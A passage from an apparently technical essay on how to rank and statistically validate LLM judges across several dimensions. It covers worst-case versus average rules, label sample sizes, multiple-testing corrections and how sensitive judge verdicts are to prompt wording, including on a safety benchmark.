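|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.750 | 0.676 | 0.511 | 0.034 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.748 | 0.682 | 0.489 | 0.022 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.461 | 0.720 | 0.873 | 0.685 | 0.591 | 0.461 | 0.155 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 | 0.619 | 0.516 | 0.486 | 0.330 |
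| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 0.506 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.592 |

Gemini has the highest mean and the highest minimum, while Opus has the smallest maximum shortfall and the highest average of its two lowest scores. Ranking the candidates by the mean minus one standard deviation gives the same order as ranking them by the mean.

Gemini and Opus are too close for any of these rules to settle the choice. Dividing each shortfall by the best score on that benchmark makes Gemini's largest shortfall 3.9% and Opus's 4.3%, so Gemini again ranks higher. Gemini also has slightly higher raw agreement on all three benchmarks. But Norman and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and differences this small could easily be noise. A tester could reasonably call it a tie and decide on other grounds. Gemini cost $2 per million input tokens and Opus $5, but Opus had less position bias, at 0.4 points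 from an even split compared with Gemini's 3.8.

Ranking by minimum score puts DeepSeek ahead of Kimi because DeepSeek leads by 0.025 on MT-Bench, although Kimi leads by 0.175 on JudgeBench and 0.047 on RewardBench. MT-Bench sets the minimum for both because its kappas are low for all 21 judges, the best of which reached only 0.511. Ranking by largest shortfall puts Kimi well ahead, whether or not the shortfalls are divided by the best score on each benchmark.

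The MT-Bench kappas are low partly because of how ties are counted, which can change a judge's kappa on that benchmark by about 0.20. If another way of counting added 0.20 to every judge's MT-Bench score, DeepSeek's minimum would become 0.545, from JudgeBench, and Kimi's would become 0.661. The two judges would swap places although neither had improved relative to the other. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, uses the term "bonus invariance" for the requirement that this never happen. The shortfall rule meets this requirement, unlike the minimum, because adding a constant to every candidate's score on one dimension also raises the score that shortfalls are measured from, so the shortfalls stay the same.

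### Problems with shortfalls

A small shortfall from the best candidate doesn't show that a candidate is good, because the best candidate may also be bad. On the creative writing test described earlier, reward models scored between 11% and 15%, so none was more than 4 points behind the best, but guessing would have scored 50%. A tester who ranks by shortfall therefore still needs an absolute minimum standard.

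The rule can also let one dimension dominate. MT-Bench sets the minimum for 15 of the 21 judges in the full comparison. If the tester switches to shortfalls, JudgeBench sets the result for 20 of them, because its kappas span a range of 0.604, compared with 0.135 for MT-Bench. That is sensible if the wider range reflects differences that matter in use, but less so if one benchmark has a more compressed scale. Agarwal and Zhang propose a version that rescales the shortfalls before comparing them. Dividing by the best score, as above, is a simpler way to attempt this.

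Finally, an extra candidate can change the order of the others. Agarwal and Zhang give an example that translates into these scores:

| Candidate | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Minimum | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Ranking by largest shortfall selects Y, although Z is nearly as good on dimension 1 and far better on dimension 2. Ranking by minimum score selects Z, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice. The shortfall ranking favors Y because of X, which is useless on dimension 2 but sets a benchmark on dimension 1 far above the scores of Y and Z. Without X, the largest shortfalls are 0.50 for Y and 0.01 for Z, so Z wins.

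This can only happen when the added candidate is the sole leader on some dimension. Puppe and Schlag use that property to characterize the shortfall rule. In the real example, Gemini and Opus lead all 21 judges on every benchmark, so including the other 16 would leave the order of the five unchanged. A tester can avoid the problem by fixing the reference score for each benchmark in advance, for example at the level of human agreement. The agreement between people measured in the original MT-Bench study corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45. All five judges exceed that, so MT-Bench would no longer count against any of them.

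### Trivial and ill-defined dimensions

The most practical objection to the minimum is that an unimportant criterion can determine it. *Autorubric* (2026) compares two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 2,793 verdicts about reports by AI research tools. Each criterion had a weight from 1 ("nice to have") to 3. The judges agreed least on weight-1 criteria (kappa of 0.477, compared with 0.566 for weight 2 and 0.532 for weight 3). If a tester treated the three weights as dimensions, the least important one would set the minimum.

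But a finer breakdown shows that the lowest score isn't always trivial. On reports by Gemini DeepResearch, the highest-ranked tool, the judges' kappa was only 0.314 on the core criteria. A tester would want to know about this weakness, because a leaderboard has to grade the strongest systems accurately. These figures measure agreement between judges, so they don't show which judge was wrong, but a tester should look at where a low score comes from before dismissing it.

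A vague criterion can cause a similar problem. When Goel and colleagues compared LLM judges with experts on research plans, raw agreement was 78% to 84% on whether a plan addressed the requirements but only 50% to 66% on whether it would be clear to execute. The low agreement was at least partly due to the judges and not just the vague wording of "clear execution", since GPT-5 reached a kappa of 0.33 on that criterion, one of its better results. The low agreement alone is therefore not a good reason to drop the criterion.

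The best protection is to include only dimensions that affect the decision. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) does this when choosing judges for safety audits. It argues that correlation with a reference judge is the wrong test, because a judge can rank the audited models correctly and still play down the most serious failures. It uses the critical-miss rate instead, the share of cases the reference judge rated critical or high that the candidate rated low or pass. The smallest judge missed 44% and two larger ones missed about 10%. When the reference judge ran again, it missed 4% of its own earlier findings. The paper therefore measures the larger judges against that achievable rate and treats their real deficit as about 6 points. Because the reference judge is also a model, this test can't detect serious failures that both judges overlook.

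### Gains on other dimensions

Ranking by the minimum ignores every score except the lowest. Suppose one evaluator scores 0.50, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, and another scores 0.51 on all four dimensions. The minimum favours the second, even though almost nobody would accept scores 0.44 lower on three dimensions for a gain of 0.01 on the fourth. Averaging the worst half of the scores favours the first evaluator, 0.725 to 0.51. The shortfall rule also favours it.

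Puppe and Schlag find that the usual axioms require a decision-maker to focus on the lowest payoff only if the ranges of possible payoffs overlap. If every payoff in one state is below every payoff in another, ignoring the bad state is just as consistent with the axioms as ignoring the good one. Among the 21 judges, the highest MT-Bench kappa is 0.511 and the lowest RewardBench kappa is 0.616. If those ranges reflect what judges can achieve, the axioms give no reason to rank judges by MT-Bench alone. Puppe and Schlag show that the shortfall rule also needs overlapping ranges, because a difference of 0.05 on one scale may not mean the same as 0.05 on another.

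The minimum can't separate an evaluator that scores 0.80 on all four dimensions from one that scores 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.95. A rule called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on, so it picks the evaluator with 0.95. But exact ties are rare in real data, and leximin still picks a minimum of 0.51 over one of 0.50, whatever the other scores are. A tester can instead keep every candidate whose minimum is within a fixed margin of the highest minimum, say 0.03, and choose the one with the highest mean. The tester needs to set the margin before seeing the scores.

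### Adding or splitting a dimension

Adding a dimension can lower an evaluator's minimum but never raise it, so a late addition can change which candidate ranks first. Splitting a dimension can have a similar effect. Suppose one evaluator scores 0.80 on warnings and a rival scores 0.76. If the tester separates warnings about doses from warnings about drug interactions, the first evaluator might score 0.95 and 0.65 and its rival 0.78 and 0.74. The rival now has the higher minimum, although neither evaluator's verdicts have changed.

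This is a flaw if someone chose the split to manipulate the ranking in favour of a preferred candidate, but not if the two kinds of warning matter separately, because the split then reveals a real weakness.

Equal-weight averages show the same problem more clearly. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, compares an option with payoffs of 8 and 2, which average 5, with one whose payoffs of 1 and 7 average 4. Splitting the second state into two copies changes the payoffs to 8, 2 and 2, which average 4, and 1, 7 and 7, which average 5. The second option now has the higher average, but neither option's minimum has changed. A tester who writes three overlapping criteria for style and one for safety will therefore distort an equal-weight average more than a minimum.

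Gustafsson proves that no rule can avoid this sensitivity while meeting four other reasonable conditions:

- Adding an option doesn't change how the existing ones compare.
- Swapping the payoffs of two states makes no difference if neither state is more likely.
- An option that is at least as good in every state and better in one always ranks higher.
- Rankings are transitive, so if A ranks at least as high as B, and B as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

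Duplicates don't affect the minimum because it violates the third condition, as the tie between the two evaluators above shows. Leximin satisfies that condition, but duplicates affect it. The objection is therefore sound, but it doesn't favour the equal-weight average over the minimum.

### When the average is the better guide

Gustafsson's result applies to decisions made without probabilities. If a tester knows how often each kind of case occurs, splitting a dimension divides its weight between the parts, and the weighted mean stays the same. That mean is also the share of verdicts the evaluator will get right.

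Suppose graders A and B will assess 1,000 answers, of which 50 depend on B's weak dimension, and treat their scores as accuracies. A will make 200 errors. B will make about 75, including 27 or 28 on the weak dimension. If every error does equal harm, B is clearly better. If errors on the weak dimension do more harm, the tester can weight them in proportion. A becomes the better choice only when such an error is more than about eight times as harmful as the others. A tester who can estimate these harms doesn't need to rank by the minimum score, which in effect assumes that only the worst dimension matters.

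The average also suits decisions in which errors offset each other. A leaderboard combines hundreds of grades for each model, so a grade that is slightly too high can cancel one that is slightly too low. Errors don't cancel when an evaluator decides which medical answers reach patients, because an overcautious verdict on one answer doesn't protect a patient who receives another that lacks a necessary warning. Even on a leaderboard, the errors must cancel for each model separately. A judge that grades one company's answers too high and another's too low could rank the two in the wrong order even if its average error were zero.

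## How many labels a worst-dimension comparison needs

Each score in a ranking is estimated from a limited number of labels, and the lowest of several estimates tends to be too low even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose an evaluator's true accuracy is 0.85 on each of eight dimensions, and a tester measures each dimension on a separate sample of 50 labelled cases. Sampling error raises some of the eight scores and lowers others, so the lowest averages about 0.78. With 400 labels per dimension, it averages about 0.825.

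If K dimensions have the same true accuracy p and n labels each, then

expected lowest score ≈ p − c√(p(1 − p)/n)

where c is about 1.03 for four dimensions, 1.42 for eight and 1.95 for 24. A candidate therefore looks worse if the tester uses more slices or smaller ones. If p is 0.85 and the tester has 400 labels, the expected minimum is about 0.81 with four dimensions of 100 labels and 0.72 with 16 slices of 25.

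Comparing evaluators that have different numbers of labels can reverse their ranking. An evaluator with a true accuracy of 0.87 on each of eight dimensions and 50 labels per dimension has an expected minimum measured accuracy of about 0.80. A less accurate evaluator with 400 labels per dimension can have a higher expected minimum, 0.825. Minimums are comparable only between evaluators with the same dimensions and the same number of labels on each.

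*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) analyses the equivalent problem for the maximum, where the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high. No estimator is unbiased in every case. The bias is largest when the true values are equal. For the minimum, it nearly disappears when one dimension is far below the rest, because the lowest score then almost always comes from that dimension.

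One alternative is to use half the data to find the weakest dimension and the other half to measure it. This overestimates the minimum on average, because the first half sometimes picks a dimension that isn't the weakest. In a safety check, overestimating the minimum is more dangerous than underestimating it. Van Hasselt cites an experiment on an artificial problem where the true error rate was 50%. The lowest error across settings was 41.7%, while choosing the setting on one set of data and measuring its error on another gave 54.2%.

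Noise also exaggerates how uneven an evaluator is. In the example with 50 labels per dimension, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is 14 points, although the true gap is zero. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that

expected variance of the scores = true variance + average squared standard error

In one simulation, a model was 80% accurate in each of 100 groups of 50 people, so the true variance between groups was zero. None of the 1,000 ordinary bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the data, contained zero. After a correction for sampling noise and the extra noise that resampling adds, 99.7% of the intervals did. A tester can use this correction to check whether the dimensions differ, but not to identify the worst one.

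### Showing that every dimension passes

To claim that an evaluator's accuracy is above 0.80 on every dimension, a tester can test each dimension at the usual 5% level without correcting for multiple tests. An evaluator that should fail is at or below 0.80 on at least one dimension. It has at most a 5% chance of passing the test on that dimension, and having to pass the other tests too can't raise its chance of passing overall. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, which *Familial inference* (2022) traces to a 1982 paper by Berger.

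Requiring an evaluator to pass a test on every dimension lowers power, the chance that a good evaluator passes. If each of eight independent tests has 90% power, a good evaluator passes all of them only 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the same problem at Spotify, which releases a product change only if tests show that none of its "guardrail" metrics has become much worse. With ten independent guardrails and 80% power on each, the joint power is below 11%.

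If each of M tests has power of at least 1 − β/M, their joint power is at least 1 − β, whether or not the tests are independent. For 90% joint power on eight dimensions, 98.75% power on each test is enough.

The uncorrected test can also be very strict. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) notes that if two independent dimensions should both fail, the chance of passing both by mistake is only 0.05² = 0.25%. A tester could raise that chance to 5% by testing each dimension at a significance level of about 22%, but an evaluator with just one failing dimension could then pass 22% of the time.

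### Showing that a particular dimension fails

Even a short list of dimensions can produce spurious failures. If an evaluator's true accuracy is exactly 0.80 on each of eight independent dimensions, testing each one for accuracy below 0.80 at the 5% level gives a 34% chance of at least one false alarm.

Holm's correction keeps that chance at or below 5%. The tester computes a p-value for each dimension, which is the probability of a score at least as low as the one observed if the true accuracy were 0.80. The tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If the three smallest are 0.004, 0.009 and 0.03, only the first counts as a demonstrated failure, although all three are below 0.05.

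The correction also applies when a tester wants to certify several evaluators or rubrics separately. Usami and colleagues tested three evaluators under two rubrics on pairs of identical computer programs. In 96 trials of each of the six combinations, the evaluators never preferred either copy, and the Holm-adjusted p-value for an error rate below 5% was 0.0436 for each combination. With a seventh combination, also with no errors, the adjusted value would have been 0.051, and none of the seven would have passed. A single claim that all of them had error rates below 5% would have needed no correction.

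Holm's method requires a fixed list of tests. For open-ended searches through many overlapping groups, *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) constructs bounds that hold for every group at once.

The data are often insufficient to tell whether an evaluator's accuracy is above or below a threshold. For example, if an evaluator is right on 42 of 50 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be on either side of 0.80.

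### Calculating the sample size

To show that accuracy is above a threshold p₀ when the truth is p₁, a tester needs about

n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

labels. Here z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 1.28 for 90% power. With a threshold of 0.80 and a true accuracy of 0.90, this gives 109 labels for one dimension. For 90% joint power on eight independent dimensions, z₂ rises to 2.22 and each dimension needs 176 labels, or about 1,400 in all. Exact binomial calculations tend to give slightly higher numbers.

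The margin above the threshold has a much larger effect. If the true accuracy is 0.85, each of the eight dimensions needs about 844 labels, for a total of about 6,750.

If the threshold applies to recall on unsafe outputs, all 176 labeled cases must be unsafe. When only 5% of outputs are unsafe, a tester sampling at random would have to label about 3,500 to find that many, so it is better to add unsafe outputs deliberately.

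One answer can supply a label for every dimension, so 1,400 labels might require only 176 answers. The evaluator's errors on different dimensions may then be correlated. A positive correlation raises the joint power and makes the minimum less biased.

Many published checks are much smaller. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* compared judges with people on 24 explanations. With 24 labels, an evaluator can make at most one mistake and still show accuracy above 0.80 at the 5% level. An evaluator that is truly 90% accurate would meet that standard only 29% of the time. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses GPT-5.4 as its judge, had only about four items in its human check for each combination of model and trigger. The paper calls this too few to estimate kappa for each model.

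### When there are few errors or none

An evaluator that makes no errors in n cases may still have an error rate as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence, or roughly 3/n. Usami and colleagues' result of 0 errors in 102 trials therefore allows a true rate of up to 2.9%. Showing a rate below 5% takes 59 cases without an error, and showing a rate below 1% takes 299.

However, a test that allows no errors is hard to pass. An evaluator with a true error rate of 1% has a 55% chance of making no mistakes in 59 cases on one dimension, but less than a 1% chance of doing so on all eight. Allowing a few errors in a larger sample gives a good evaluator a much better chance of passing.

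Bootstrap intervals can be badly wrong when an evaluator makes no errors in the sample. In the test with computer programs, gpt-oss-120b correctly preferred a working program to a faulty one in both orders on all 96 tasks under each rubric. Every resample of those results is also perfect, so the bootstrap interval was 100% to 100%. Usami and colleagues warn that this does not mean certainty about new tasks. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, starts at about 96% for the same results.

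In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no scores on 15 to 100 items. In Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals were too narrow nearly everywhere, and for paired yes-or-no data, none reached its stated coverage even with 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

A minimum sample size is sensible, but it can exclude the groups that most need checking. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing performance in subgroups, lets users exclude groups below a chosen size because groups defined by combinations of features quickly become very small. Lum and colleagues warn that excluding small groups can further marginalise the people in them. If a small group matters to the decision, the tester should collect more labels for it or report it as untested.

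### Partial pooling

A tester with few labels can use results from the other dimensions to steady each estimate. Partial pooling moves each score towards the average:

pooled score = average + B × (score − average)

B = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the true standard deviation between dimensions and σ is the standard error of one score. Suppose the average is 0.85, τ is 0.04, and σ is 0.05, which is roughly the standard error with 50 labels. Then B is 0.39, and a dimension that scored 0.70 has a pooled score of about 0.79.

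If the 0.70 was bad luck, 0.79 is the better estimate. If the evaluator really is that poor on warnings, pooling has hidden most of the fault. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) aims to minimise the average squared error across all subgroups, which is squared bias plus variance. That aim suits describing a whole set of subgroups, but a method can reduce the average error while making the estimate worse for one unusual subgroup, which is the one worst-dimension selection is meant to find.

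*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses partial pooling in Bayesian models of AI graders. The models estimate each human or AI grader's strictness partly from other graders of the same type. They can also include a separate effect for each combination of grader and test item, which would show whether a grader is unusually harsh on particular questions.

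The model also gives an uncertainty range for Krippendorff's alpha. In one example, alpha was below zero, but removing each grader's average strictness raised it substantially. Most of the disagreement had come from consistent differences in strictness, which are easier to correct than random errors.

All of their examples use simulated data, so they show what the method can do but not how well it works on real evaluators. The examples also pool across graders rather than dimensions. A tester who adapts the model to dimensions should report the raw scores next to the pooled ones and collect more labels wherever the two differ enough to change the decision.

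### Spending labels on the weakest dimensions

Giving every dimension the same number of labels can be wasteful. Suppose a tester expects an accuracy of 0.95 on seven dimensions and 0.90 on the eighth, with a threshold of 0.80. About 70 labels on each of the seven and 176 on the eighth give roughly 90% joint power, for a total of fewer than 670 labels, compared with 1,400 for equal samples. If the expected accuracies are wrong, the false-pass rate stays at 5% but a good evaluator is less likely to pass.

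Adaptive methods update the guess as labels arrive. *Active Bayesian Assessment for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) directs labels towards the groups most likely to be the worst. *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* (2018) addresses the admission question more directly, by sampling until there is enough evidence to decide whether the lowest of several averages is above or below a threshold. The tester can show failure by concentrating labels on one bad dimension, but needs enough evidence on every dimension to show a pass.

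A simple way to allocate labels is to label 50 cases per dimension and then add more where the score is lowest. This can miss a weak dimension that scored well by luck in the first 50 cases. An evaluator with a true accuracy of 0.75 on a dimension has about a 5% chance of getting at least 43 of 50 right, which would make that dimension look safe. If the tester keeps adding labels until a dimension passes, each extra look is another chance to pass by luck, so the test has to account for the stopping rule and can't be an ordinary 5% test.

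Choosing the individual cases more carefully can also reduce the number of labels needed. *Metric Match*, by Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), draws 20 random subsets of cases and computes the candidate judge's agreement with other AI models on each. People then label the subset on which that agreement is closest to its value on the full dataset. Across 15 datasets, this method reduced the error in estimated human-judge correlations by 18.7% compared with random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy.

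Those savings may not carry over to a pass-or-fail test. The method beat random selection in 84% of comparisons for estimating the correlation, but in only 65% for deciding whether the correlation was above a threshold. It gives a single estimate without a guaranteed error bound, and it assumes that disagreement between models predicts disagreement with people. That assumption is least likely to hold on dimensions where all the models share a weakness. The method is useful for early screening, but a tester should still use random samples for the final claim.

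Once an evaluator is in use, its weak dimensions also need more human labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having the judge score every output and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of output where the judge's scores predict human ratings poorly. Arawjo estimates that combining judge scores with human labels makes each human label worth about 1.5 labels when the squared correlation between judge and human scores is 0.4. If the squared correlation is below 0.2, Arawjo considers the judge too poor to use.

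### Comparing candidates on the same cases

Suppose evaluator A is 90% accurate on a dimension and evaluator B is 85% accurate. If the tester gives them separate cases, detecting the difference with 90% power at the one-sided 5% level takes about 745 labels for each, or 1,490 in all. If both evaluators grade the same cases, each label counts for both. Their errors probably also overlap, because some cases are hard for every evaluator. If A alone is right on 8% of cases and B alone on 3%, about 370 labels are enough.

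McNemar's test makes this comparison for yes-or-no verdicts. It ignores cases that both evaluators got right or both got wrong, and checks whether the rest favour one evaluator by more than chance would explain. Arawjo recommends a version called mid-p for small samples. With many candidates, the comparisons are strongly related because they use the same cases, so simple corrections for multiple comparisons can be too strict. For at least 30 cases, Arawjo's simulations favour the Romano-Wolf procedure, which accounts for this.

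Pairing helps less when the tester compares the candidates' lowest scores. If A's lowest score is on warnings and B's is on dose accuracy, the two scores come from verdicts on different questions, so much less of the noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The tester should compare the candidates on each dimension as well.

Repeated calls are not extra cases. If an evaluator judges each of N cases m times and the correlation between its results on the same case is ρ, the calls contain about as much information as

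Nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Judging 50 cases ten times gives 500 calls, but with a correlation of 0.8 they are worth only about 61. For this reason, Usami and colleagues averaged the two presentation orders for each task and resampled whole tasks, so their 970 calls counted as 485 tasks. A tester who treats every call as independent will get intervals that are too narrow.

### Confirming the winner on fresh cases

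Selecting the candidate with the highest minimum adds an upward bias to that candidate's measured minimum. Suppose ten evaluators all have a true accuracy of 0.85 on eight dimensions, and the tester estimates each score from an independent sample of 50 labels. A typical evaluator's measured minimum is about 0.78, but the highest of the ten is about 0.82. If the tester measures the winner again on 400 fresh labels, 50 per dimension, its expected minimum falls back to about 0.78.

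Choosing among several candidates also weakens the guarantee of the intersection-union test. The test needs no correction for the number of dimensions, but it does need one for the number of candidates. Suppose ten candidates each have a true accuracy of exactly 0.80 on one dimension and are nearly perfect on the others. Each has about a 5% chance of passing by mistake, so if the tests are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does. Testing all the candidates on the same cases changes this figure but doesn't remove the problem.

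*Statistical Performance Guarantee for Subgroup Identification with Generic Machine Learning* (2023) addresses a similar problem in choosing which people to treat. An ordinary confidence interval is generally unreliable for a group that was chosen using the same outcomes. The paper uses a wider band that remains valid for every group under consideration.

For evaluators, using fresh cases is simpler. The tester can rank all candidates on a modest shared set, choose one, and run the full test on new cases for only that one. With eight dimensions, a threshold of 0.80 and an expected accuracy of 0.90, the second stage still needs about 1,400 labels. Testing the runner-up if the chosen evaluator fails creates a second chance to pass by luck, so the plan should limit the number of attempts and divide the 5% error rate among them.

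## Testing whether verdicts survive a changed prompt

An evaluator's scores may depend on the wording of the rubric, no matter how many labels a tester collects. To measure how much, the tester can reword the prompt in ways that should not affect the verdicts and run every version on the same labelled cases.

### Writing the variants

Some changes are easy to make and should leave a sound evaluator's verdicts alone:

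- Paraphrase the rubric without adding or dropping a requirement.
- List the criteria in a different order.
- Swap the two answers, if the evaluator compares pairs.
- Change the output format, for example from a single word to a structured record.

Swapping the order of the answers matters because Norman and colleagues found that a judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still favour whichever answer comes first. The tester makes one change at a time, keeps the cases and settings the same, and records a score for every dimension under every variant. The tester should also count unreadable replies separately, since a new format can break the output parser without affecting the model's judgement. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 points. But their software counted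 any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and kept no record of it, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

A reworded prompt tests a judge's stability only if it requires the same judgement as the original. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) use a program to check that the two prompts in a pair allow the same answers, give each answer the same meaning, use vocabulary for the same criterion and aren't near-duplicates. They had withdrawn an earlier version of their benchmark because one prompt reversed the meaning of the answers, which made consistent judges look inconsistent. These checks can't show that two prompts set an equally strict standard, so people should read the pairs too. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had three annotators rate whether pairs of their prompts required the same task,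 and the average rating was 76 out of 100.

A stricter rubric is meant to change a judge's verdicts. Usami and colleagues told a judge to treat small differences as ties, so a fair test of its new verdicts needs labels that follow the same rule. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows how easily a tester could miss such a change. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions, and Yorke ran each set twice. When the criteria put accuracy first, the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than between identical runs, but the aggregate score barely moved.

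Changing the format of a judge's response can leave most verdicts unchanged. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had a judge use a new format and give its evidence and reasoning before its verdict, and 275 of 299 verdicts (92%) stayed the same. Yorke's experiment tested a version of the instructions that asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. The share of prompts with changed outcomes was 28.2 percentage points higher than between identical runs. Because this version made several changes at once, the result doesn't show which ones mattered.

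### Rerunning the original prompt

Verdicts also changed in Yagubyan's repeated trials, even though the prompt stayed the same. When the model's randomness was set to zero, the average share of verdicts that differed from the judge's majority verdict fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Yagubyan also tried a second prompt with the same meaning on ten questions, running 20 trials per prompt. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 judge-question pairs. Some of those verdicts were probably so close that another 20 trials with the first prompt would also have changed the majority.

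Bellibatlu and colleagues separate the two causes by running each prompt twice:

cost of rewording = agreement between identical runs − agreement between wordings

For example, Llama 3 8B rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5. Its ratings all matched when the prompt was repeated, but only 66.8% matched when the prompt was reworded, so rewording lowered agreement by 33 percentage points. This difference is misleading when a judge is inconsistent even with the same prompt. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave matching ratings for 63.0% of summaries with identical prompts and 62.8% with different ones. The difference is close to zero only because its ratings already changed so often when the prompt didn't. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where agreement between runs with identical prompts is below 90%.

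### Which dimensions are fragile

Across 25 judges, rewording the prompt reduced agreement by 18.1 points on the coherence of summaries, 5.7 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on which answer people preferred and 3.4 on which passage was more relevant. The mean loss of about 8 points understates the loss on coherence and overstates the other three. Coherence was the only task scored on a five-point scale, which leaves more room for small changes, but it still had the largest loss when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the scale to two levels.

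Subasic and colleagues tested five judge models, each with five wordings of the prompt. They measured how well each model's verdicts agreed across wordings with Fleiss' kappa, an agreement statistic for more than two raters. Kimi-K2.5 had the highest average over eight criteria, at 0.47, but its agreement was only 0.15 on whether a reply was understandable. GPT-4o averaged 0.42 and never fell below 0.23 on any criterion. Choosing the judge with the highest minimum rather than the highest average would therefore mean picking GPT-4o over Kimi-K2.5.

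For comparison, kappa was 0.89 for identical runs and 0.80 for people grading under the same reworded instructions. The gap is large, though kappa's sensitivity to rare labels may exaggerate it on the yes-or-no criteria.

### What rewording did to a safety benchmark

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much a judge's prompt affects the results of HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Six models answered the requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every response harmful or not harmful under each of 12 prompts. Six prompts had the judge assess a response claim by claim, and the other six had it make a single overall assessment. In each group, three prompts gave the judge the role of a safety expert and three gave it no role. Each set of three differed only in wording. All 12 prompts defined harm as specific information that someone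 could use to carry out the harmful act.

| Model tested | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate | Largest change from wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |

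The last column compares only prompts with the same structure and role. DeepSeek's harm rate was 21.1% when the prompt began "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" and 35.1% when it began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". If a company released only models with harm rates below 20%, DeepSeek would pass under three of the 12 prompts.

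Most of the instability came from copyright requests, whose harm rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4. Averaged over the six models, the overall harm rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, and copyright, a quarter of the requests, can account for about 10 of those 12 points. The shared definition of harm may be part of the cause, because it fits instructions for making a weapon much better than a passage copied from a novel. The harm rate for harassment didn't vary at all, but only because the judge never found a harmful response in that category, so the result doesn't show that the judge would recognise one reliably.

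Rankings were much steadier than harm rates. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, averaged 0.89 between prompts, and DeepSeek had the highest harm rate under all 12 prompts. Zhang reports that GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet changed places in 83.6% of resamples, but a resample counts if their order differs between any two prompts, which happens easily when two models are nearly tied. In the original data, Sonnet's harm rate was higher than GLM's under only two prompts, by 1.8 and 0.2 points. Prompt wording therefore matters much more for a fixed safety threshold than for a ranking.

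Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate. Zhang also didn't measure how often identical runs disagreed, although the judge's randomness was set to zero.

### Reading the table of dimensions and prompts

Suppose a tester runs an evaluator of medical answers on 100 labelled cases per dimension. The invented table shows its accuracy under each prompt.

| Dimension | Prompt in use | Same prompt again | Paraphrased | Criteria reordered | New format |
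|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose accuracy | 91% | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |
| Drug interactions | 86% | 87% | 85% | 84% | 86% |
| Warnings | 84% | 85% | 76% | 73% | 82% |
| Referral to a doctor | 82% | 82% | 84% | 81% | 83% |

The lowest score in the whole table, 73%, is a poor overall score for the evaluator because it comes from the least favourable prompt, which nobody plans to use. It is also more affected by noise, since adding prompt variants lowers the expected minimum just as adding slices does. If an evaluator's true accuracy is 85% on each of eight dimensions, with 100 labels per dimension, its lowest measured score under one prompt averages about 80%. With four prompts there are 32 scores, and if their errors were independent, the lowest would average about 78% even if the prompt made no difference. The actual average would lie between 78% and 80%, because every prompt uses the same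 cases.

The main result should be the lowest score under the prompt in use, which here is 82%, for referrals. The tester can also report each dimension's average over the four different prompts. The lowest average is 79%, for warnings, so the prompt in use made the evaluator look better at warnings than it usually is.

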